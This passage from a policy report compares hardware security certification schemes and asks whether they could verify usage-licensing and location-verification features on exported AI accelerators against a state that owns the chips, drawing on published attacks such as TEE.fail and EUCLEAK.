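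The AWS Nitro Card Security Engine shows how long this can take. Amazon uses Nitro cards in its cloud servers for work such as storage and networking, so this is data-centre hardware but not an AI accelerator. The dates below come from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT entry* for the laboratory stage and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the CMVP stages. (The sec-certs project archives certification records, including daily copies of NIST's lists.)

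| Stage | Began | Days |
|---|---|---|
| On the list of modules under laboratory test | 17 September 2024 | 249 |
| Review pending | 24 May 2025 | 301 |
| Awaiting a reviewer | 21 March 2026 | 28 |
| In review | 18 April 2026 | 25 |
| Comments with the laboratory | 13 May 2026 | 9 |
| Comments with the CMVP | 22 May 2026 | 14 |
| Finalisation | 5 June 2026 | 0 |

The two waiting periods were probably one, because NIST seems to have renamed its stages. The label changed from "Review Pending" to "Pending Review", and sec-certs records the same change for another Amazon module on the same day, along with a change from "In Review" to "Review" for an Intel module. If so, the Nitro module waited 329 days, and review and comments took 48 days. The whole process took more than 20 months from the start of laboratory listing.

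The resulting certificate covers rather little. sec-certs' *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE* lists it as number 5310, at level 1, with Acumen Security as the laboratory and an expiry date of 3 June 2031. The module encrypts and decrypts data with the AES cipher and computes hashes (short fingerprints of data). It does not offer digital signatures, which location verification would need. The certificate also carries a caveat that there is no assurance of the minimum security of keys loaded from outside the module. If another part of the server supplies a weak key, or leaks a key before loading it, the data will be exposed even if the certified module works perfectly.

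Amazon Web Services' *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) ties the validation to one firmware version and two hardware versions. NIST's *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine* describes an older Nitro module, validated under FIPS 140-2, as a multi-chip module that also authenticated messages, whereas the new one is a single-chip module without that service. Anyone who checked only the product name could easily confuse the two certificates.

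### What the boundary leaves out

Some certified modules are a small part of a processor. The CMVP list of 24 July 2026, preserved in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), has entries from Google for a random number generator, a storage encryption engine, and an engine that encrypts and compresses data. Intel lists an engine inside the management controller of one of its laptop processors. A vendor can properly use such a certificate in federal sales, because it shows that the encryption is sound, but a regulator needs to know about the rest of the chip.

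Suppose a chip reports how much computation its holder has used. A counter measures the work, firmware reads the counter and writes a report, and a cryptographic block signs the report. If the vendor draws the evaluation boundary around the block alone, the laboratory will check that the block computes signatures correctly, controls access to its signing key and erases the key on command. If the holder then replaces the firmware with a version that divides every reading by ten, the certified block will put a valid signature on a false report, even though every statement on the certificate is still true.

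The same gap can appear in usage licensing. If the regulator's public key sits outside the boundary, the certified block will correctly verify licences against whatever key the holder has put there. For location verification, the boundary would have to include the path the factory uses to load the signing key and any debugging port that someone could use to read it.

A regulator that accepts "a FIPS 140-3 certificate" as proof would therefore leave the most important decision, what goes inside the boundary, to the vendor. For a usage licence, the rule would have to require that the boundary contain at least the counter, the regulator's public key, the code that checks the signature and the circuit that stops the chip. FIPS 140-3 testing would still cover only their cryptographic and protective functions. The standard does not require that a counter measure computation accurately or that a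 stopped chip stay stopped.

### Common Criteria: claims and attackers

Common Criteria can cover those functions because it lets a vendor make any kind of security claim. The vendor sets out its claims in a document called a security target, which identifies the part of the product under evaluation, the threats it faces, the functions that counter them, and the conditions the vendor assumes. An accredited laboratory checks the product against this document, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. In a security target for location verification, the vendor could name the chip's holder as the attacker and claim that the holder cannot extract the signing key.

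The security target could also claim much less. A vendor that writes its own can leave the firmware out of the evaluated part, or assume that the owner keeps the device in a guarded room. The evaluators will then disregard attacks that this assumption rules out. Protection profiles were invented to deal with this problem. A government or a group of buyers writes the requirements once for a whole class of products, and each vendor's security target has to conform. A profile for AI governance features could define which parts every vendor must have evaluated, and forbid vendors from assuming that the owner guards the device.

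The assurance levels from EAL1 to EAL7 describe how closely the evaluators examine the product and how it came to be made. At the lower levels they need only general design documents and test results. Higher levels add source code, more rigorous descriptions of the design and, at the top, formal proofs of the kind Rockwell Collins produced. Each level includes a vulnerability analysis, called AVA_VAN, in which the evaluators look for ways to defeat the product. It has five grades, which assume progressively stronger attackers:

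| Grade | Attacker the product must resist | Lowest score a successful attack may have | Included from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic, using publicly known weaknesses | 10 | EAL1 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic, after the evaluators' own analysis | 10 | EAL2 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic | 14 | EAL4 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 20 | EAL5 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 25 | EAL6 |

The score measures how hard an attack is. Under the general Common Criteria method, evaluators add points for the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge the attack requires, and for how difficult it is to get access to the device. If they find a practical attack that scores below the threshold for the grade, the product fails.

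Suppose an expert can extract a location key in two months with specialised equipment and only public information. The time scores 7 points, the expertise 6 and the equipment 4, for a total of 17. If the attacker is a thief who must keep the device for more than a month without anyone noticing, the difficulty of access adds 10, and the total of 27 is high enough for AVA_VAN.5. If the attacker owns the chip, access adds nothing, so the total stays at 17 and the same product fails AVA_VAN.4. The regulator therefore has to look at the assumptions in the security target as well as the grade.

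### Conformance in the United States, physical attack in Europe

The American scheme has moved away from open-ended attack. After certifying INTEGRITY-178B at EAL6, NIAP stopped accepting evaluations in which a vendor picks its own claims and assurance level. It now requires exact conformance to an approved protection profile, so a vendor can claim no more and no less than the profile contains. NIAP's profiles prescribe tests for each requirement, much as the Derived Test Requirements do for FIPS 140-3. Evaluators usually do only a light vulnerability analysis, in which they search public sources for known flaws in the product and its components, test those that might apply, and do some probing of the interfaces. NIAP's profile for network devices assumes that the owner protects the device physically, so laboratories have no reason to open the case.

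This tradeoff makes sense for an agency buying firewalls, because the agency can compare products on equal terms and vendors get results while the products are still on sale. The Commerce Department would learn little from such evaluations about how well a chip would resist attack in a hostile laboratory.

European schemes built up the opposite kind of expertise on chips for bank cards and passports. Criminals can buy many such cards and take them apart, so evaluators assume they will. The standard European protection profile for security chips requires AVA_VAN.5 even though its base level is only EAL4. Evaluators work from the chip's design documents and a supply of samples. They dissolve the packaging, inspect the circuits under a microscope, put needles on internal wires, fire lasers to cause errors, and record power consumption and radio emissions while the chip uses its keys. Laboratories,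 certifiers and chip makers share a partly confidential catalogue of attack methods and add new ones as they appear.

Their scoring method also suits a regulator better than the general one. It gives an attack two sets of points, one for finding it the first time and another for repeating it on a new chip. These correspond closely to F and v, the fixed and per-chip costs in the formula for an attacker with many chips. But the method adds them together, so an attack that took a year to find but minutes to repeat can still score high enough for the chip to pass. That may be acceptable for a bank card, which the bank can cancel, but not for a usage limit on 100,000 accelerators. A regulator would want the repetition score reported separately, with its own minimum, which would take little extra work because the evaluators already calculate it.

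The European Union has brought these national arrangements into one scheme, the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC), which has been open for applications since 27 February 2025. National schemes had until 27 February 2026 to finish evaluations already under way, so for most of 2026 EUCC has been the usual route for new Common Criteria certificates in the EU. Older national certificates remain valid until they expire.

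Under EUCC, the vendor applies to a certification body, commissions a laboratory, and supplies the security target, design evidence and samples. The laboratory writes a technical report, which the certification body reviews before issuing a certificate, normally for up to five years. The vendor must then monitor for new vulnerabilities and report on their effect. EUCC defines two assurance levels. "Substantial" covers AVA_VAN.1 and 2, while "high" covers AVA_VAN.3 to 5 and involves national authorities in the process.

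EUCC normally reserves its two highest levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, for products with an agreed attack method. These are chiefly smart cards and similar chips, and devices built around a tamper-resistant box, such as payment terminals. A small security chip beside an AI accelerator would probably qualify. The accelerator itself, with tens of billions of transistors and a large body of firmware, does not fit either category well, so laboratories would have to agree on how to attack it before its vendor could seek either level.

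### What accelerator vendors have certified

Nvidia has taken at least one AI accelerator, the H100, through FIPS 140-3. The chip received certificate 5446 at Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement from Corsec, the consultancy that worked on the project. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* lists the H100 as under laboratory test since 22 February 2024. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates certificate 5445 to 28 July 2026 and certificate 5461 to 5 August, so the H100's came at about that time, some 29 months after testing began and about four years after Nvidia introduced the chip.

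This is progress, and it shows that an accelerator can get through the scheme. But Level 2 physical security only provides evidence of tampering, which would not stop a state that has diverted an H100. For comparison, a hardware security module (a device for guarding keys) sold by Thales reached Level 3 in August 2026, according to Intelligence Community News' *Thales TCT’s post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3*.

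The level also does not show whether a governance feature would be inside the boundary. In the H100's confidential computing mode, security hardware on the chip signs a report of the firmware the chip started with. Location verification could reuse this signing system. A regulator would have to check the module's security policy to see whether the certificate covers the whole system, from the stored key to the firmware that requests a signature. Independent researchers cannot easily supply what the policy leaves out. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the system as proprietary and hard to analyse because detailed specifications are scarce.

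Nvidia has another module in the queue, Vera PSC, named after its Vera data-centre CPU. According to sec-certs, it joined the CMVP list in August 2026 and was still under review on 6 November. AMD had two security coprocessors in review in July, both from processors for personal computers, and has had Versal, a family of programmable chips, under laboratory test since August 2025. Neither the July list nor NIST's November list shows an AMD Instinct accelerator, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. This is weak evidence that none is being tested or reviewed, since vendors can choose not to be listed, but it fits a market in which customers have seldom demanded more.

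Two other certifications involve Nvidia products, but not its data-centre chips. wolfSSL's *NVIDIA Jetson GPU boards getting FIPS 140-3 OE certification* concerns wolfSSL's own encryption software, which it is having validated to run on Nvidia's small Jetson boards. Nvidia holds a Common Criteria certificate from the Dutch scheme for the virtualisation software in DRIVE OS, its operating system for vehicles. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* records that the evaluation included AVA_VAN.3, so Nvidia has experience of an evaluation in which someone looks for attacks.

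### Firmware reviews under OCP S.A.F.E.

Large data-centre operators wanted more than these certificates offered, and many commissioned their own security audits. A supplier with several large customers might go through much the same audit several times. In October 2023 the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares hardware designs, launched S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) so that one review could serve all of a supplier's customers.

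The vendor picks a security company from an approved list and pays it to review a device's firmware. The reviewers get the source code and look for exploitable flaws, for instance in the code that checks signatures when the device starts. After the vendor fixes what it can, the reviewers check the fixes and sign a short public report that identifies the exact firmware by its hash and lists the significant problems that remain.

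The hash would be especially useful to a regulator, because a chip that signs a report of its firmware can show that it is running the version the reviewers examined, provided the signing key is safe. This connects the evaluation to the chip in the field, which a FIPS certificate for a named version does not do by itself. A S.A.F.E. review can also cover code that the vendor would leave outside a FIPS boundary, including the firmware that reads a usage counter or handles a location request.

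S.A.F.E. provides evaluation without certification, because the customer, rather than a public authority, reads the report and decides whether the remaining flaws are acceptable. This works for a cloud company choosing parts for its own servers, but a customer who intends to defeat the governance feature could use the list of unresolved flaws to plan an attack. A regulator could keep the review and its hash, receive the full findings in confidence, and make the decision itself. The regulator would still need a hardware laboratory to find out whether someone with a laser could extract the key on which the firmware report depends.

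## Testing against an attacker who owns the chip

How hard a laboratory must attack a chip in testing depends on who will hold the chip and for how long. The NSA's procedures rely heavily on the custody assumption that the holder wants the device's security to work. Cleared users keep a Type 1 encryptor in protected places, and someone outside their unit checks the inventory that lists it. If an enemy captures one, the users erase its keys if they can and report the loss, and the government stops trusting any keys the device held.

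Militaries have long protected secrets in equipment that an enemy might capture. *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of a security textbook by the Cambridge engineer Ross Anderson, describes naval codebooks weighted to sink and a wartime American cipher machine fitted with charges to burn it. Enemies often captured keys anyway by surprising the crews, so designers built machines that erased their settings when someone opened the case. All these measures protect a secret during the short period when a device is changing hands.

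With an exported AI chip, there may be no such moment, because the party that the governance feature constrains may buy the chip lawfully and keep it for years. The attacker's goal is also different. An enemy with a captured encryptor wants to read messages, whereas a state with diverted accelerators wants to keep computing on them with the governance feature disabled. Anderson points out that some industries already face this problem, because the business models of printer and pay-TV decoder makers turn their own customers into attackers.

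### Type 1 requirements without a friendly holder

Security fault analysis carries over to AI chips, but it is more demanding when the holder is hostile, because the holder can cause faults deliberately instead of only suffering them by accident. In 2002 Anderson and his colleague Sergei Skorobogatov reported that a photographic flashgun mounted on a microscope could make selected transistors malfunction. Anderson says that inducing faults with light has since become a standard security test. Anyone analysing a usage licence must therefore assume that a transistor will fail at a moment the holder chooses, and check that the chip still refuses to run without a licence.

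Control over manufacturing matters for AI chips too. Anderson recounts Edward Snowden's claim that the British intelligence agency GCHQ hacked the systems that the card maker Gemalto used to load keys into SIM cards, and copied the keys for millions of them. A state that did this to an AI chip maker could forge location reports without opening a chip. Evaluators would have to examine the factory's key-loading system as closely as the chip itself.

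Accounting for each device is much less effective for AI chips than for encryptors. The government can cancel a missing encryptor's keys, but a missing AI chip keeps working unless it regularly needs something from the regulator, such as a new licence.

Emergency erasure is even weaker, since the holder has to trigger it and an attacker who owns the chip will not. A vendor could have the chip disable itself when a sensor detects an intrusion, but a false alarm would then destroy an honest customer's property. According to Anderson, temperature is the worst source of false alarms. Aircraft holds can reach −40°C, so a module that erases itself when frozen may not survive delivery, and his group has bought modules on eBay that did not work when they arrived. The maker of an expensive accelerator would probably make its sensors less sensitive to avoid false alarms, and evaluators would need to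 find out what an attacker can do without triggering them.

### The Defense Department's anti-tamper programme

One US government programme makes a more suitable assumption, that a foreign laboratory may eventually take a weapon apart at leisure. Armies lose weapons in battle, and the United States sells them abroad. Since 1999 the Defense Department has asked its weapons programmes to protect critical technology against this. Its directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015, amended December 2020) defines anti-tamper work as engineering intended to "prevent or delay" exploitation of that technology, including alteration of the system.

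Delaying attackers is a sensible goal for AI chips too. Accelerators lose value as faster ones appear, so a governance feature that resists attack for five years may achieve most of its purpose.

The directive makes the military services and defence agencies responsible for setting each system's requirements. They consider how much harm a compromise would do and how exposed the system will be, then design and test the protection. They must also arrange an evaluation independent of the weapon's programme. As executive agent for the whole department, the Air Force writes the technical guidance and confirms, before a system is exported, that it meets its requirements. The NSA advises on designs and checks that the cryptography is as strong as the tamper protection around it.

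According to AcqNotes' *Testing for Anti-Tamper*, a guide for defence acquisition staff, the programme manager writes and funds the test plan, and the executive agent or a service's own agent must approve it. The tests use actual or representative components. DSCA's *Anti-Tamper Policy Compliance*, part of the US government's manual on arms sales, reserves the government's right to build anti-tamper technology into weapons sold abroad, so foreign buyers cannot opt out of it.

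The Commerce Department could copy the check before export, which the Chip Security Act does not clearly provide for, but it should be more careful about copying how the programme sets requirements. *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Defense Department largely left individual programme managers to decide which technologies were critical, so one office might protect a technology that another left exposed. Intelligence agencies sometimes gave a programme contradictory assessments of how well foreign countries could reverse-engineer its equipment. A Defense Intelligence Agency group that produced such assessments stopped completing them for about six months in 2006, and one programme waited six to nine months for its assessment.

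Managers of four of the five programmes with experience of choosing protections also had difficulty judging how much protection was enough. Officials in another office thought that meeting the NSA's hundreds of general information security requirements should be enough, although those requirements do not guarantee resistance to tampering.

The executive agent's office had four staff when GAO reported. Its budget was about $33 million a year in fiscal years 2017 to 2019, according to the Air Force budget document *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agency*, so by then the programme was more than a small policy office. But a later GAO summary still listed anti-tamper among the programmes with work to do. The 2008 audit did not examine whether any weapon's protection was sufficient, so it does not measure how well the tests predict what a foreign laboratory can do.

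Payment cards are a commercial product whose holder may be the attacker, which is why European laboratories test their chips at AVA_VAN.5. Visa and some other organisations have specified penetration testing since the late 1990s. Unlike a chip regulator, the issuing bank can also watch the account and cancel the card.

### How deep each evaluation goes

The two commercial models differ so much in depth that they need separate columns. The NSA column relies more on inference than the others because the agency does not publish its test plans.

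| | NSA Type 1 | FIPS 140-3 laboratory | European chip laboratory, AVA_VAN.5 | State holding the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the design | From the proposal onward | Documents and source code for the module inside the boundary | Design documents and samples | None at first, but it can steal or reconstruct the design |
| Equipment | Secret, probably extensive | What the prescribed tests require | Lasers, microscopes, probes | Whatever it can buy, rent or build |
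| Time | Secret | Two to four months for typical Level 1 testing | A set budget | Years |
| Secret attack techniques | Probably many | Little use for them | A partly confidential shared catalogue | Its own |
| Freedom to go beyond a checklist | Probably wide | Narrow | Wide, within the vendor's stated claims | Complete |

Access to the design mainly saves evaluators time, and attackers can succeed without it. Anderson reports that almost none of the real attacks on smartcards used inside information, and that most began with a card bought at retail. When the attacker is a state that can steal documents, a regulator should therefore disregard the points that Common Criteria scoring adds when an attack requires inside knowledge.

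The equipment gap between governments and private laboratories has narrowed. In 1991, IBM proposed a classification of attackers in which "funded organizations" had the most advanced analysis tools. Anderson says that clever outsiders now rent such tools. One of the most useful, the focused ion beam workstation, can cut and rebuild the wiring on a chip and rents for about a hundred dollars an hour.

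Both the NSA and commercial laboratories would find a whole accelerator harder to test than a smartcard. Most smartcards in 2019 had features of about 90 nanometres, and lasers could still disturb circuits with 28-nanometre features. Leading AI chips have much finer features, so both attackers and evaluators would find it harder to aim at a particular transistor. An evaluator's failure to find an attack would therefore be weaker evidence that none exists.

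Time helps the attacker partly because attack techniques improve after the evaluation ends. In 2001 Anderson advised the chip maker Actel on a design with countermeasures to the attacks then known. By 2009 Skorobogatov had read the chip's encryption keys using a light detector sold to amateur astronomers. Even an excellent evaluator in 2001 would probably have passed that chip. A certificate for hardware that will stay in use for years therefore needs an expiry date or repeated testing, and a plan for chips already abroad when a new attack appears.

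The NSA probably has knowledge that private laboratories lack. It breaks into other countries' systems, and its staff have long experience of equipment that must remain safe after a component fails. The security specialist Brian Gladman, whom Anderson quotes, considered this the one area where the "closed world" was still well ahead of the open one. However, the NSA would have a reason not to use everything it knows. If it rejected a commercial chip because of a secret technique, the vendor would want to know why, and an explanation might expose a method that the agency uses against others.

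A checklist can still require serious protection at its top level. According to Anderson, experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack under the earlier editions of FIPS 140. But he and his students spent five years on the IBM 4758, a bank security module certified at Level 4, and never worked out how to defeat its hardware, though they did find flaws in its software. So a laboratory scheme can certify hardware that resists skilled attackers, at least when that hardware is a small module designed to resist them.

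### Who has the skill

Skilled people are now scarcer than machines, and Anderson says this in particular of reverse engineers, who work out a chip's circuits from images of its layers. They can learn the work in a graduate course at Cambridge or at semiconductor companies, which need people to find out why chips failed. They can also learn it at commercial laboratories that take chips apart to look for patent infringement or to make compatible products. This steady business lets the laboratories keep a team together between security jobs.

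Work in the same market also trains potential attackers. Anderson notes growing demand for reverse engineering, particularly in China, where commercial laboratories charged about 30 cents per logic gate when he wrote. If the Chinese government wanted to defeat an AI chip, it could hire from an established industry.

The NSA can offer its experts attack work that no private employer could legally give them, and in 2000 it described its staff as large and experienced. But people who evaluate its equipment need clearances, which excludes many of the best academic specialists. European smart card laboratories can recruit more widely, and they regularly test products from competing vendors. A laboratory that mainly does low-level FIPS testing gets much less practice because it seldom has to attack silicon. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence of a team's recent attacks on comparable chips,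 because accreditation alone would not distinguish a team that attacks chips from one that mainly checks documents.

Recent official evidence on government capacity is indirect. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) lists insufficient staffing as one difficulty in deciding which sensitive military technologies the United States may share. About 7,000 arms sales cases a year go through that process, and one of its specialised reviews covers communications security. These officials decide on exports and do not attack chips, so the finding is only weak evidence about the NSA's laboratories. It does suggest that an export rule requiring specialist government review of every accelerator would need new staff.

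### Why finding most flaws may not be enough

Even a skilled evaluator with far more time than the attacker can miss the flaw that the attacker finds. Anderson's essay *Why Information Security is Hard* explains why. The figures here are illustrative but follow his reasoning.

Suppose a product has n flaws, and a tester would need M hours on average to find a given one. An attacker who can use any of them needs only about M/n hours to find the first. If n is 1,000 and M is 100,000 hours, that is about 100 hours.

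If an evaluator tests the product for T hours before it goes on sale, the share of flaws still undiscovered is e^(−T/M). Finding 90% of them takes about 230,000 hours, or 115 years of one person's work at 2,000 hours a year. The vendor fixes all 900, leaving 100. The attacker can still find one of these in 100,000/100 = 1,000 hours, which is about six months' work for one person and 1/230 of the evaluator's effort.

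If the product is simpler and has 10 flaws instead of 1,000, the same evaluation leaves one on average, with about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of leaving none. If one remains, the attacker needs about 100,000 hours, or 50 years of one person's work, to find it. A state can fund that search too, but it may use decades of staff time and find nothing. A regulator thus gains more by confining a governance feature to a small block of circuitry than by paying for a longer evaluation of a large one.

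This model treats every flaw as equally hard to find and testing as a random search. Real evaluators and attackers both start with the most likely places, so a good evaluator should catch more of the flaws that an attacker would find early. But if the attacker knows a technique that the evaluator does not, the evaluator may never find the flaws that technique reveals, however long it tests. Two teams with different backgrounds are therefore probably better than one team working twice as long.

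### One chip or the whole product line

The damage from a flaw also depends on how many chips it compromises. Anderson points out that an attacker who breaks a bank card can steal from one account. Pay-TV cards often shared a universal key, so one successful attack could let a pirate sell hundreds of thousands of copies.

An attack can also fall between these cases. At 30 cents a gate, reconstructing a smartcard with 100,000 gates costs about $30,000. The attacker pays this once, and each further card costs only as much as reading out its memory. For an attacker with many chips, the reconstruction is the fixed cost F and the memory readout is the repeat cost v.

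For an AI chip, v depends on the designer's early choices. If all chips share a secret, or if the firmware has a flaw that the holder can exploit through software, the first successful attack may defeat the whole product line. If each chip has its own location key, the attacker has to extract the keys one at a time.

Where the designer puts that key also matters. Some methods of reading a key destroy the chip that holds it, and Anderson considers them of limited interest when every device has a different key. If the location key is inside the accelerator, the attacker loses an accelerator for every key extracted this way. If it is in a small security chip on the circuit board, the attacker can destroy that chip and use the copied key to answer location checks, and the accelerator may keep computing. The security chip is easier to certify at a high level, but the evaluation must then cover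 what the accelerator does when the security chip is missing or replaced.

Testing must also cover the connection between chips. One early pay-TV card had its cryptographic processor on a separate chip, which passed keys to the main processor, and pirates tapped the wire between the two.

### The 2025 attacks on confidential computing

Recent attacks on servers show what happens when a product's makers assume that whoever holds the hardware can be trusted, but its users do not. Confidential computing keeps a customer's data encrypted in a server's memory, and the processor signs a report that its protections are active. Cloud companies offer it so that customers don't have to trust every administrator. Some blockchain projects go further and accept anyone's machine, wherever it is, if its signed report is valid.

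In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise an attack they made public in October 2025. With physical access, they extracted signing keys from an Intel server with fully trusted status and could then forge reports. They also passed Nvidia's confidential computing check by presenting a report from a different computer, while running work on a graphics processor outside the protected environment. The attack also affected AMD's current server processors.

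The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had estimated around $170,000 for a comparable set-up. If the Commerce Department relied on the earlier research to estimate the cost of circumvention, its figure would be at least 170 times too high. An evaluator asked for such a figure should try to build the attack cheaply, since published costs may reflect only what the first team happened to buy.

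Two attacks related to TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM, also date from 2025, but SecurityWeek reports that they worked only against an older generation of memory. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* describes BadRAM, a 2024 forerunner that needed less than $10 of equipment.

The vendors mostly replied that physical attacks were outside the scope of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel also considered the attack out of scope, according to The Hacker News (2025), which reported no evidence that criminals had used it. AMD has sometimes done more than its stated scope requires. It responded to BadRAM with firmware updates and advice on physical security (AMD, *Undermining Integrity Features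 of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*). In December 2025 it released fixes for another physical attack that it considered out of scope (AMD, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption in current processors by updating their microcode. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that a fix requires new hardware. It also observes that machines in guarded data centres are better protected, because an attacker has to reach the server. That is a reasonable defence for a cloud company's customers, but it does not help a regulator who suspects the company that owns the data centre. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had already argued that designers should include physical access among the threats.

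The forged reports also show how an attack on one machine can compromise a whole system. Each Intel machine has its own key, but a service that accepts any valid key will accept reports signed with a stolen one from any computer. A regulator can limit this damage by recording which key belongs to which AI chip and rejecting any report about one chip that is signed with another's key. The evaluation would have to include the regulator's checking software, which a certificate for the chip alone would not cover.

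Chuang and colleagues say that since the disclosure, some confidential computing services have begun to check that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or to accept only specific processors known to be in one. Export regulators cannot rely on this remedy, because the chip's location is what they need to verify.

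## Comparing the flaws that each kind of evaluation missed

AMD and Intel never claimed that their server processors would resist the physical attacks of 2025, so those attacks are poor evidence about evaluators' skill. A published flaw is better evidence when it lies inside the part that evaluators examined and they already had the technique to find it. How long the flaw went unnoticed and how much the attack cost also matter. A flaw that a student finds in a month with borrowed equipment reflects worse on the evaluators than one that nobody could have found without new mathematics.

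Commercial laboratories have missed serious flaws that meet these conditions, including some at the highest grades of vulnerability analysis. Far fewer flaws in government-evaluated equipment are public. The published failures are not good evidence that the NSA evaluates more deeply, although it may well do so.

### Four flaws in laboratory-tested products

| Case | Product and evaluation | Who found the flaw | Time unnoticed | What the attack needed | Inside the evaluated scope? |
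|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUCLEAK, 2024 | Infineon security chips; Common Criteria, AVA_VAN.4 or 5 | NinjaLab, a security company | 14 years | A few minutes with the opened device, and about $11,000 of equipment | Yes |
| ROCA, 2017 | Infineon key-generation software; FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL5+ | Mainly university researchers | At least 5 years | A public key and rented computing time | Yes |
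| TPM-Fail, 2019 | STMicroelectronics security chip; Common Criteria EAL4+ | University researchers | Unclear | Timings of many signatures, without opening the chip | Yes |
| PIN terminals, 2008 | Ingenico i3300 and Dione Xtreme; Visa approval, and Common Criteria for the Ingenico | University researchers | Unclear | Basic technical skills and access to a terminal | Yes, but between the protected parts |

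EUCLEAK is the most troubling of these flaws for anyone who hopes to rely on European chip laboratories. Infineon's chips protect the keys in many login tokens, passports and payment cards. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab reported that one step of the chips' signing process varied slightly in duration depending on a secret number, and that this variation could be measured from their electromagnetic emissions. He used it to recover the signing key of a YubiKey 5, a popular login token. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security consultancy NCC Group reproduced the attack in late 2024.

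By Roche's count, about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5, the two highest grades, had missed the flaw. If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of catching it, all 80 would have missed it with a probability of 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. So either the chance was much lower than 5%, or the evaluations were not independent. The second explanation is at least partly right, because evaluators of a new chip version normally reuse earlier results for unchanged parts, and European laboratories work from a shared catalogue of attacks. The 80 evaluations may therefore have included only a handful of fresh attempts to break the signing code.

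A software fix may not reach devices already sold. Infineon corrected its software, and according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, the German certification authority had to recertify some products because they met the criteria only with the update. But Yubico's customers cannot update the firmware on YubiKeys they already own, so older keys remain vulnerable.

ROCA was also a flaw in Infineon software, and exploiting it required no physical access. An RSA key pair, widely used for signing and encryption, is generated from two large secret prime numbers. The public key contains their product, and anyone who can work out the two primes from it has the private key. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Klinec, Matyas and colleagues, 2017) showed that the software chose its primes from a much smaller set than the key length implied, which made this normally infeasible calculation practical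 for the affected keys. The paper estimated the computing cost at under $100 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key.

Those figures are costs that recur for every key, so they correspond to v in the earlier formula. A state could probably afford $40,000 to free one accelerator from location checks, but would hesitate to pay that for each of 100,000, and the price would fall as computing got cheaper. Coatings and tamper sensors would not help, because the attacker needs only the public key.

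CRoCS's *ROCA*, a page by the Masaryk University group that discovered the flaw, dates it in certified devices to 2012 or earlier. The affected chips went into identity documents, and in 2017 Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. An ordinary functional test would have missed the flaw, since the primes really were prime and the signatures verified. Finding it required examining how the software picked the primes, and Common Criteria evaluators at EAL5+ had the design documents they needed to do that.

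The third case is the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip in many computers that holds keys and signs reports of the software the machine started with. A location feature would use its signing key in much the same way. In *TPM-FAIL* (2019), Daniel Moghimi and colleagues recovered signing keys from an STMicroelectronics TPM and from Intel's firmware version of a TPM by measuring how long signatures took. They succeeded with and without administrative privileges, and in one experiment they attacked the Intel TPM across a network. They also saw uneven timing in TPMs from Infineon and Nuvoton.

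The STMicroelectronics result reflects badly on its evaluation because the certificate covered side-channel attacks (those that infer secrets from time, power or emissions), and timing attacks were not new, since the cryptographer Paul Kocher had published them in 1996. Moghimi and colleagues did not conclude that certification is useless. They expected to find similar problems in hardware security modules, partly because most of those had never had any outside testing, and they proposed an evaluation process that keeps changing as attacks improve.

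In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two shop terminals for entering PINs. Most of the individual protections worked as intended, but together they left a path on which an attacker could read card details and PINs. Their summary, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, warns that fraudsters with basic technical skills could use this information to make counterfeit cards for cash machines abroad and some in the UK.

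That summary describes the Ingenico terminal as certified under Common Criteria. Anderson has explained elsewhere that a laboratory evaluated it by the Common Criteria method, but that Britain's certification body never certified it. If so, the case counts against the laboratory and Visa's approval scheme, but not against a government certifier. It also shows that vendors and banks can use a standard's name loosely, a practice a regulator would have to prevent.

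### Counting vulnerabilities across certificates

Four cases cannot show how often certification fails, because researchers choose to write about failures. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) addressed this question by collecting the records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates (1,631 active and 3,725 archived) and linking them to the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalogue of known flaws.

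Each entry in that database lists the affected products by vendor, name and version. The researchers' software compares these details with the title of each certificate. It requires the same vendor and a compatible version, and then measures how similar the names are. The researchers checked at least 100 of the resulting matches by hand, and nearly 90% were correct.

Janovsky and colleagues found that some certification requirements are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This mildly supports the laboratory model, since higher assurance levels contain more demanding requirements. But certificates at different levels cover different kinds of product. They criticise an earlier study of EAL4+ certificates because its results apply only to chips and smartcards, which differ significantly from the other categories. A smartcard chip runs much less code than a firewall, and fewer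 outsiders have the equipment to attack it, so it could have fewer entries in the vulnerability database even if its evaluators achieved nothing.

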